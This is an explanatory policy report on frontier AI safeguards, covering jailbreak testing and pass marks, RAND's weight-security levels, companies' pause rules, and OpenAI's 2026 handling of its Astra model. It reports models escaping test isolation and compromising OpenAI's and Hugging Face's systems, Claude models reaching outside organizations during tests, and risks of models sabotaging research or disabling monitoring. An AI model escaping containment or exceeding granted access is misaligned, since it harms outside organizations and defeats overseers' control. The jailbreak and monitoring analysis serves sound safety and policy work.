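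Classifiers and monitoring can add protection beyond refusal. If a classifier caught 95 percent of the attempts that got past Astra's training, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would fall from 59 percent to about 4 percent. The real chance could be higher, since an attacker may design a jailbreak to defeat both layers at once. Monitoring also makes repeated tries risky. Someone who needed 30 separate answers, with an 8.5 percent chance each time, would have to make about 350 requests on average, and most would be refused, which could draw attention to the account. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak avoids this problem, because most further questions get an answer.

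That is why the percentage of attacks blocked and the time needed to find a universal jailbreak can give different impressions of a system. One of Anthropic's early systems blocked 93.1 percent of a set of strong attacks from its bug bounty, close to Astra's figure on a different test. Yet people had attacked that system for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

### Setting a pass mark

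A pass mark therefore has to specify the attackers' skill, how much time and how many tries they get, and how much harm a success could do. For example, it might require that none of ten experienced red-teamers, given automated tools, 100 hours each and unlimited accounts, gets accurate answers to more than half of a secret set of bioweapons questions. The numbers are open to dispute, but a test this specific would show clearly whether a system had passed.

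Anthropic came close to this in 2023, when it required its model to withstand world-class experts for dozens of hours per topic. The winners of its public challenge needed 50 hours on average, and AISI's expert needed 7 hours for the better defended of its two systems. Neither test was the one in the policy, so the results don't show that any model failed it, but they do suggest the standard was demanding. Anthropic now promises protections at least as good as the first Constitutional Classifiers. That standard is easier to meet and harder to interpret, because the benchmark stays at its early-2025 level while the threat grows as models become more capable.

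Any assessment of the testers' skill has to include what they know about the system. Anthropic gave British and American government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. A system that withstands testers with this access has passed a harder test than one whose testers saw only refusals. The number of tries matters most for automated attacks. At the production classifier's measured rate of about 5 serious jailbreaks per million attempts, the chance of finding at least one would be about 0.5 percent in 1,000 attempts and about 40 percent in 100,000.

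Harm per success is the hardest item to specify. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. It adds up scores for how much the jailbreak lets attackers do beyond what their existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. Reviewers may raise the result but not lower it.

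A jailbreak's rating on the scale depends on what other tools can already do. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw disclosed in December 2021. This would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but today it rates zero because every scanner detects the flaw. If a pass mark forbade release while any known jailbreak rated 3 or above, a model that failed could pass later with the same safeguards, because public tools had gained the same abilities. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common rating system.

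AISI has published principles and a template for evaluating misuse safeguards, which could make results easier to compare. A common method would not settle how much protection is enough, however. Safeguards built to meet a strict pass mark also block some legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including for defenders.

### From test results to an estimate of risk

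Ideally, the pass mark would follow from how much risk people are willing to accept. In a partial attempt at this in 2025, Anthropic estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak for its protected models would be available on at most 1 day in every 5 to 10. It based this judgment on how rarely testers found such jailbreaks, how likely it was to notice them, and how fast it could repair its classifiers.

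The share of days on which a jailbreak is available equals the time it takes to find and fix one, divided by the average time between new ones. Suppose the limit is 1 day in 10. If each jailbreak stays open for 10 days, the company can tolerate one new public jailbreak every 100 days. If it closes each within a day, it can tolerate one every 10 days. Fast repair can make up for a weaker classifier, but only against attackers who need help over a long period. An attacker who needs only an afternoon of help could wait for a day when a jailbreak is available. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against threats that need little guidance, though it thought them less likely.

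To estimate the probability of catastrophe from availability, one would also need to know how many people would try, how many would succeed with the model's help but fail without it, and how much damage they would do. Red-teaming doesn't measure any of these. If estimates of the number of attackers differ by a factor of 100, so will the estimates of risk, however carefully a company has tested its classifiers. Anthropic declined to set a numerical target for this reason, saying that real-world statistics could not support one.

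The usual alternative is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. AISI published an example for misuse safeguards, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, in May 2025. In a safety case, a developer can state weak assumptions openly and say what evidence would overturn them. Anthropic did some of this in its 2025 assessment by listing developments that could undermine the conclusion, such as a black market in jailbreaks or leaked credentials from exempted customers. If one of them materially weakened the argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer had 30 days to investigate and take corrective action.

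## Protecting model weights from theft

A thief who copies a model's weights escapes the developer's filters and monitoring and can cheaply train away the refusals. Running the stolen model is also cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), compares the reported $78 million cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 with the cost of running a frontier model of that period, which was less than $7 per million words. A thief would also need the model's basic design, but RAND thinks the design is harder to keep secret than the weights and might be inferred from them.

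A developer can often fix a jailbreak within days, but it cannot recall stolen weights, which the thief can copy, sell or post online. The developer may not know about the theft, since the most capable attackers usually stay inside a network for years before anyone notices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing cases at Meta and the French company Mistral.

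The risk of theft begins during training, as soon as a copy of a capable model exists. RAND therefore covers training, research and internal use as well as services for customers. A model that a company never releases still needs protection until the company deletes it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also acknowledges that developing and testing more capable models internally carries risks. If a rule requires security checks only at release, thieves may already have had months to steal the weights.

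### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons, and assessed which attackers could carry out each one. From this it derived five security levels (SLs), each of which includes all the measures of the levels below it. A single gap, such as a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, can defeat the other measures.

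| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, regular software updates, basic access limits |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, corporate spies and insiders | Few people with access, joint approval for sensitive actions, software that makes copying hard |
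| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

The same country can be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5. SL4 covers operations that a leading state can run more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the handful that matter most to it. A developer with SL4 security might therefore keep a state's hackers out for years, then lose its weights once the state makes them a priority. RAND is also less confident about SL5, saying that such a system could "plausibly be claimed" to stop its attackers, while it describes the lower levels as "likely" to stop theirs.

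The tighter the limit on the rate of outgoing data, the longer it takes to steal model weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in about half an hour at 1 gigabyte a second, but would need 23 days at 1 megabyte a second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. A company that has implemented every SL5 measure might therefore still not know whether its weights are safe.

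### Where developers stand

There is little public evidence of how secure developers actually are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some commit to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. In 2025, Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's study, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that if American security depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would be "years away" from being able to do it.

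Writing from inside Anthropic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky thinks the company probably meets a security standard that doesn't cover threats from sophisticated insiders. But he worries that its focus on a few prominent measures, especially limits on outgoing data, led it to neglect routine improvements that would help against many kinds of attack.

Karnofsky also said that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that within two years the company would have models needing security against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

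The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies, data centers and government, has set the most specific target for SL5. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's preliminary draft, focuses on work that takes years to prepare, such as building secure facilities and getting chipmakers to add protections.

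Under the draft, systems that handle the weights directly would sit in enclaves, each inside a single building and on a network with no outside connections. Staff would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, at least with current methods. The group also doesn't know whether private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help.

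*AI Security Priorities* (2026) says more firmly that SL5 needs the government, because companies cannot provide the necessary counterintelligence or secure sites on their own. Companies also have too little reason to pay for SL5, since each extra layer of security costs more while much of the benefit goes to the public. Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposed that the government own them.

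### What the companies' policies require

The three leading developers' policies differ considerably, even for similar dangers.

| Policy | Threshold | Security requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 security |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | At least ASL-3; roughly SL4 recommended for the whole industry |
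| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automated AI research | Research into much stronger security, and central logs of AI development; roughly SL4 recommended for the whole industry |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | High | Risks "sufficiently minimized" before release |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Critical | Risks "sufficiently minimized" during development too |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0, 2025 | Substantial help in causing a mass-casualty event | SL2 |

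Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security to stop theft by criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, most employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. This is close to SL3, except that it does not cover sophisticated insiders. DeepMind's SL2 is much weaker, since RAND does not expect it to stop crime syndicates, terrorist organizations or insiders. SL2 would therefore fall short of Karnofsky's 2024 example, which required protection against terrorists.

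OpenAI's requirement is the hardest to judge. Nevo found no commitment to concrete security measures or benchmarks in OpenAI's 2025 framework, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. OpenAI reported adding security controls in 2025 as its models approached the High threshold in biology. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was rewriting its framework and tightening network access and permissions after an unreleased model reached external systems during testing.

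None of these requirements has a clear pass mark. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes Anthropic for giving only a vague estimate of the resources it will devote to containment, with no measurable standard for the result. RAND suggests that at SL3 a well-funded outside team attack the system with access to its design and code, and that at SL4 testers try to extract the weights. A policy could require such a team to fail before work continues, as Anthropic's 2023 policy required expert jailbreakers to fail.

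### The insider exclusion of May 2025

Until May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees under the control of a government. On May 14, eight days before activating ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It described this on its website as a "minor revision" to a footnote.

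The policy's changelog gives Anthropic's reasons. In the biological scenarios that ASL-3 addresses, the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unprotected model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this, and that the few employees who could steal the weights did not change the risk much. In its scenarios for automated AI research, the main danger was sabotage by the AI system itself, which did not depend on theft.

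The first argument is reasonable about likelihood, but a theft could do more lasting damage. An employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unprotected model at once, and Anthropic could not fix that the way it would fix a jailbreak. If 50 employees could steal the weights, and each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a theft would be about 1 percent a year. Whether that risk is acceptable depends mostly on how much harm a theft would cause.

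The change also moved ASL-3 further from expert advice. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk deserving significant effort, and reducing that risk is a key goal of SL3.

Critics can read the timing as Anthropic lowering its standard just before it had to meet it. Karnofsky's later account partly supports them. He recalls that people disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it required preventing even skilled employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. If the company had applied that standard, it would probably have had to delay Opus 4. His account also supports a milder interpretation, in which Anthropic was settling an ambiguity and had never clearly promised the stricter version. Either way, the company chose the reading that avoided a pause, and no outside body had to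 approve that choice.

### SL4 becomes a recommendation

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Under its earlier policy, it expected to need protection against state-level theft for more capable models, especially if AI research accelerated dramatically. Williams and Freund equate this planned standard, called ASL-4 security, with SL4, although they note that Anthropic never clearly defined it. In the rewritten policy, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry but does not promise to follow that recommendation alone.

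The company's main reason was that pausing alone could let less careful developers take the lead. Karnofsky added that the ASL-3 work had been urgent and focused, but the goals for ASL-4 were so daunting that staff could only try long shots or make gradual improvements and hope for more time. He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the threshold, since the alternative was a very costly halt. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

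Williams and Freund judge that Anthropic weakened its future security commitments but kept its existing protections. The old policy set a high standard, but an escape clause let Anthropic lower it if competitors did not match it. The new policy sets a lower standard, which Anthropic will raise only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund accept much of the company's reasoning and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let the old commitment appear more binding than it was.

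In the rule's terms, Anthropic lowered R, so it no longer has to stop if it lacks SL4 security. Its remaining promises are mostly to try to improve security. By April 2026 it had launched its planned research projects on stronger security, which may eventually make SL4 easier to reach.

Anthropic suggests that stopping thieves backed by top-tier states would likely require SL4, but even that recommendation may be too low for automated AI research. A model that could replace a leading company's researchers would be a top-priority target, and RAND designed SL5 for such targets. Thiergart and colleagues name a company approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for SL5.

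Anthropic allows the required level of security to vary with the likely attackers. If a credible safety regime bound all leading developers, they would not need to guard against theft by one another. An international agreement could therefore reduce the security a company needs and make that security easier to require.

### When no developer can meet the requirement

Karnofsky supports his case with a sentence from RAND's 2024 report: "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." RAND meant only that nobody could yet defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with existing products and ordinary industry practice. It deliberately left out measures that needed novel research or might prove infeasible, so the obstacle was mainly years of development and construction. RAND did not call SL4 impossible, and SL4 is the level Anthropic moved to its recommendations. The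 case for that change rests on Karnofsky's own judgment about time and competition.

Based on the SL5 Task Force's dates, a strict requirement for SL5 at the start of 2028 could pause a model for about one year if the security was ready at the end of 2028, or two years if it was ready only at the end of 2029. If the buildings and hardware already existed, the developer could order the move to SL5 six months before the model arrived and avoid a pause. Preparing early is therefore valuable even if nobody is sure that SL5 will be necessary.

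Nevo proposes a partial solution for a model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected. The government would build small pilot facilities that could run models but not train them from scratch, and a developer could move its model there in an emergency. The model would still be of some use there while larger facilities were being built. Karnofsky would probably count this as close to a pause, since few customers could use the model.

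SL5 security also has to be tested, and a company can't easily do this itself because ordinary security testers lack the secret methods and resources of a leading state. Nevo suggests quarterly test attacks by American military and intelligence agencies, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. If a company had to meet SL5 before resuming development, it would therefore probably need the government's cooperation, even if it paid for all the security. There is a separate dispute over whether a condition that no developer can yet meet amounts to a ban.

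### Open release and leaked methods

Once a developer publishes its weights, anyone can copy them, and RAND notes that securing particular copies then has no value. A policy that requires weight security above a threshold should therefore also prohibit open release above that threshold. Otherwise, a developer could satisfy the security rule by publishing the weights. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a security rule of this kind in the European Union's code of practice, which emphasizes preventing unauthorized copying until a model is publicly released or securely deleted. Such a rule does not settle whether the developer may release the model.

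Open models also limit how long it is useful to secure a closed model's weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that advanced open-weight models tend to be several months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model crosses a capability threshold and an open one does so six months later, guarding the closed model's weights delays public access to that capability by at most six months. Security can still matter, because defenders can use the delay to prepare and the newest closed models will usually be ahead of open ones. But if a developer pauses for 18 months to improve its security, the capability it was guarding could have been public for a year by the time it finishes.

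*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting weights misses the more basic problem. Users can remove a model's refusals with a few dozen training examples, and many companies let customers retrain closed models through their online services. This is a good argument for controlling such services, but retraining a hosted model is not equivalent to having its weights, because the company hosting it keeps its filters and monitoring in place.

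Someone who cannot steal the weights may still be able to steal the knowledge needed to train a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that research methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can pass some of them on. A thief would still need data and computing power to use these methods, so guarding the weights does more to keep dangerous models from small groups than from wealthy states.

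## What stops: release, internal use or training

Customers can misuse a model only after they get access to it. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they can reach a copy, and a model can take unauthorized actions as soon as its developer lets it run code or use a network. A developer that is missing a safeguard therefore has to choose which work to stop. If it chooses badly, the pause can set back its work without removing the danger.

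### From one capability to all larger training

| What stops | What can continue | Harm it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Access to one capability | Release of the rest of the model | Misuse of that capability |
| Access for unvetted users | Use by vetted customers and staff | Misuse by anonymous customers |
| All outside access | Staff use and training | Misuse by any customer |
| Some or all staff use | Training and testing | Misuse by employees, and sabotage by the model inside the company |
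| Particular training runs and tests | Other research, and sales of existing models | Unauthorized actions during that work |
| All larger training | Small experiments, and sales of existing models | Dangers from more capable models |

The table runs from the narrowest scope to the widest, but a wide halt does not always include the narrower ones. A developer can stop training and keep selling its existing models. It can also release one model while holding back work on others. When OpenAI announced on September 1, 2026, that it would soon release Astra, it was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs.

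Withholding one capability disrupts the least work. But unless the developer trains a separate model without that capability, the public model still has it, and only refusals, classifiers and account checks stop people from using it. A jailbreak that defeats these measures makes the capability available again. Keeping the whole model from the public avoids this weakness, because anonymous attackers can't send it a jailbreak.

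Limits on internal use address dangers that exist even if the model is never released. Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage by AI systems to be greatest inside major AI companies. A model that staff rely on heavily could influence how the company trains later models, or distort the evidence about whether they are safe. Employees could also misuse the model, since internal tools are often less restricted than products. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry have controls strong enough to restrain any employee, including the chief executive.

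Some kinds of training also let a model act on real systems. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks that may involve running code or using software tools, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that the model may not have finished its safety training at that stage.

Testing can be just as risky. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident during the company's internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, when it had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it. A rule that stopped release or training but allowed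 testing would not have prevented this.

Halting training does little to prevent theft, because the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. It limits what a thief could gain by keeping the weights from becoming more capable, but the developer still has to secure the existing copies, take them offline or delete them.

### What four companies' rules halt

Most safety frameworks combine several of these scopes. The comparison below covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Google's framework also applies to Google DeepMind's models. Google published its current version in April 2026, and Meta published its framework the same month.

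| Policy and threshold | Release | Internal use | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025: High | Waits for adequate safeguards | In cybersecurity, large-scale use waits for safeguards against harmful acts by the model | May continue with suitable security |
| OpenAI, 2025: Critical | Waits for adequate safeguards | Needs adequate safeguards | Halts until OpenAI has specified Critical standards; also needs adequate safeguards |
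| Anthropic, before February 2026: ASL-3 | Waits for misuse safeguards | Needs safeguards, which since 2024 could be access controls and monitoring | Waits for security |
| Anthropic, July 2026: automated AI research | Delayed in two competitive situations | No separate halt | Delayed in the same two situations |
| Google, April 2026: misuse | Needs adequate misuse safeguards and security | Needs adequate security | Needs adequate security |
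| Google, April 2026: automated AI research | Needs adequate safeguards and security | Needs adequate security, plus safeguards if the use is high-risk | Needs adequate security |
| Meta, April 2026 | Waits for validated safeguards | Counts as a form of deployment | Also tied to validated safeguards |

OpenAI has the clearest instruction to stop development, but its 2025 framework contains two different conditions. In the list of thresholds, development halts until the company has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risks during development. Someone who read only the list could conclude that work may resume once the standard is written, which might take days, even if meeting it might take months. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it introduced stricter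 security requirements and paused the internal activities that did not yet meet them, rather than all work on the model.

The framework's requirements at the High level also vary by type of danger. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehavior before wide internal use, but a model rated High in biology does not. This makes some sense because a model with strong hacking skills could disable the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to catch every other problem. For AI self-improvement at the High level, the only specific requirement is security.

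OpenAI was already rewriting this framework in August 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment in November.

Anthropic used to have one of the broadest rules. In 2024 it restated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment of models able to automate AI research if it has a clear lead, or if every relevant competitor can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and Anthropic has not yet matched their safety measures. It makes no similar promise for biological weapons, although it still undertakes to maintain its ASL-3 protections. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate.

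Google distinguishes most clearly between safeguards and weight security. For misuse risks, it requires safeguards only for external deployment, but weight security also affects whether further development is acceptable. For automated AI research, it extends safeguards to high-risk internal use, where the model could cause harm without any customer using it.

Google can, however, accept weaker security than it recommends if the protection matches what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes a stricter security standard in this version but criticizes the continued reliance on internal judgment.

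In its earlier framework, Meta promised that it "will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. The corresponding sentence in the 2026 framework omits those words and refers only to a table of measures, but other parts of the document still make both development and deployment depend on safeguards that Meta has put in place and validated. Meta also lowered its thresholds, which now cover models that would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario rather than those that would "uniquely enable" one.

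Meta's published example so far concerns release. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that the model reached the "high risk" threshold before mitigation. Meta released the model in July 2026 after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

An earlier edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed conditions for halting development as a feature these policies shared. Since then, Anthropic has made its promise to halt depend on competitors, and Meta has dropped its most explicit wording. Companies still commonly make release conditional on safeguards, but their promises to stop training have become less definite.

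### The case for stopping only release

A release-only rule burdens the developer much less than restrictions on internal work do. The company loses sales but not research time, because staff can keep improving the model and using it in their work. OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments after the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

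How much a pause disrupts a developer's work depends largely on how broadly the developer applies the restriction. Stopping a test that could reach the internet is far less disruptive than stopping every experiment in the company. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then decided job by job which could resume. This was disruptive, but it targeted the danger more closely than a halt to all training would have.

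A better argument for allowing training during a pause is that safety work needs it. Developers cannot fully test a model's safeguards without running the model, and many safeguards come from training. Astra refused far more jailbreak attempts than its predecessor partly because OpenAI trained it with new techniques. A ban on all training until the model was robust against misuse might prevent the work needed to end the pause.

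This is a good reason to exempt some training, but not all of it. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first. It also ran smaller training experiments to study its models' behavior before going ahead with the largest run. But it is hard to decide what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, so a developer could use a broad exemption to continue much of its ordinary product development.

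Another reason for lawmakers to prefer release is that it has a date and outsiders can see that it happened. During training, a developer may save hundreds of versions of a model, retrain some and abandon others, with no obvious point at which a new model exists. Companies' compliance documents reflect this emphasis. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses Californian and European law, covers models the company has deployed externally, but it covers internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that they get around human oversight.

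A law that pauses release would have to define which events count as release. Meta distinguishes limited, controlled, closed and open releases, and a controlled release may reach only a set percentage of a product's users. Google may give a model to a small number of trusted testers without its formal capability assessment if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

A law could also tie requirements to events in training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The start of a large run is a definite event that the developer knows about, but a regulator would not know unless the company had to report it or let inspectors in. Rules about training are therefore possible, but they require more access to companies than rules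 about release do.

### The case for reaching into training

The Hugging Face incident shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, and the problem is not limited to OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations during misconfigured tests. Release rules do not cover such cases. They may leave the most capable models with the fewest protections, because developers test new models before finishing their safeguards and sometimes turn safeguards off.

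Defenders of release-only rules can reply that the remedy is better containment, which doesn't require a company to stop training. The evidence partly supports them. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards it was using in its products at the time would have prevented the incident.

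That reply works against a ban on training but not well against a conditional halt. If good containment would have prevented the incident, the developer should not run the model with powerful tools until that containment is in place. The restriction can be temporary and limited to the risky work. OpenAI's underestimate is also a reason not to wait for proof of danger before imposing the restriction.

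The risk of theft supports a similar conclusion, because weights can be stolen before a check at release. Someone who favors release-only limits could reasonably compromise by accepting a separate security rule, as Google does for misuse, and letting training continue whenever the weights are secure. The two sides would still disagree about what to do when the developer cannot meet the security requirement. Further training would then make the unprotected weights more valuable to a thief, so a rule that allows it gives up on security when it matters most.

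A finished model also creates pressure to release it. By the end of training, the company has spent the money and seen what the model can do, and the model loses value as competitors catch up. The people judging its safeguards may therefore find it harder to say no, even though a six-month delay may lose about as much revenue before training as after it. Karnofsky described this kind of pressure at Anthropic.

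However, testers get the best evidence about a model once it is finished. A developer that stops early because of a forecast may spend months protecting against an ability that never appears. The prospect of revenue can also speed up work on safeguards. Commercial pressure does not always lead to a release, as OpenAI showed when it delayed Astra in 2026. The pressure can still make the decision worse, but a developer can reduce that risk by setting the pass mark before training ends.

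Which activities a developer should stop depends on which protection is missing. If the only gap is in a filter for customers' requests, stopping release is enough. If a model might break out of its test environment, the developer should stop the tests and training runs that give it the opportunity. Halting all larger training makes sense when the next model is likely to need security or containment that the developer does not have, because withholding the finished model from release would not prevent its theft or escape.

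### Limited release to vetted defenders

In cybersecurity, developers have tried options between full release and no release. In 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to vetted defenders. OpenAI made Astra broadly available but at first restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

The reason is that the same ability can be used to repair systems or attack them. In expert tests, OpenAI found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combine them into an attack that ran commands on the computer. In another test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. If defenders get such a model before attackers have anything comparable, they can use the time in between to fix flaws that would otherwise stay open. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of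 frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window".

Suppose attackers will have a comparable model in six months, and a software company needs two months to find the serious flaws in its software and three to fix them. If the company gets access to the model now, it will finish with a month to spare. If the developer withholds the model from everyone for three months, the company will finish two months too late. A complete halt can therefore increase the danger when attackers will soon have the same capability anyway. The argument is weaker if the capability is far ahead of anything attackers could get, or if defenders cannot repair the damage it enables. It applies poorly to biological weapons, because finding a dangerous design does not give defenders a quick way to protect people from it.

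Vetting also excludes some people who would have used the model well. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would keep agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities. Large organizations are probably easier to vet than the volunteers who maintain much of the world's shared software, so the restrictions may exclude people whose work many others depend on.

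Claude Mythos Preview is available only to vetted users, so its safety depends mainly on who has access and how well they protect that access. Astra's safety also depends on whether OpenAI can stop millions of ordinary users from reaching the restricted abilities. OpenAI's approach lets the public benefit much more from the model, but a jailbreak could bypass the restriction.

OpenAI recognizes "trust-based access" as one possible argument that a release is safe. The developer has to show that the people who get the model will not use it to cause severe harm, which becomes harder as more people get access. If each vetted organization has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 5 percent with 50 organizations and 63 percent with 1,000. A developer can compensate by monitoring vetted accounts closely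 and limiting what each one can do, but it cannot assume that an access program will stay safe as it expands just because it was safe for the first few testers.

Vetting customers does not contain the model inside the developer's own systems. OpenAI noted that the danger of unauthorized actions applies to internal development as well as deployment, and it added monitoring in both. For the same reason, outside testers need secure facilities of their own. OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to its testing partners for their riskier work with Astra.

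## The 2026 holds at OpenAI and Anthropic, step by step

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 is the clearest public example of a company stopping work because a model might have crossed a written capability threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic held back other work that year, but mostly because models had misbehaved or the company had raised its own standards.

### Astra from August 7 to September 3

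OpenAI's framework treats a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. On August 6, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

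OpenAI announced the finding on August 7 and paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and encrypted model weights. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company planned to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

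On August 18, OpenAI reported a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many jobs involving Astra were also waiting for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1 it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on September 3. By then OpenAI was already training future versions.

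OpenAI's evidence had grown stronger since early August. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Astra far outperformed Sol on this version too.

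OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical for 25 days, and when it settled the question, it also declared the safeguards sufficient. It never announced both that the model was definitely Critical and that its safeguards were inadequate. A rule that applied only after the capability was proven would not have required any of the August restrictions.

### What the threshold caused and what the incident caused

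Astra was not involved in the earlier Hugging Face incident, in which other OpenAI models escaped from a test. OpenAI cited both that incident and the finding about Astra as reasons for slowing down, while *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) attributed the pause to the escape.

The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was mainly a response to the incident. OpenAI described it that way on September 1, and the timing fits. OpenAI gave no exact dates, but on August 18 it wrote about the pause in the past tense. If the two weeks were over by then, they had begun by August 4, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI also introduced a monitoring requirement that did not depend on that conclusion, since it covered all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol.

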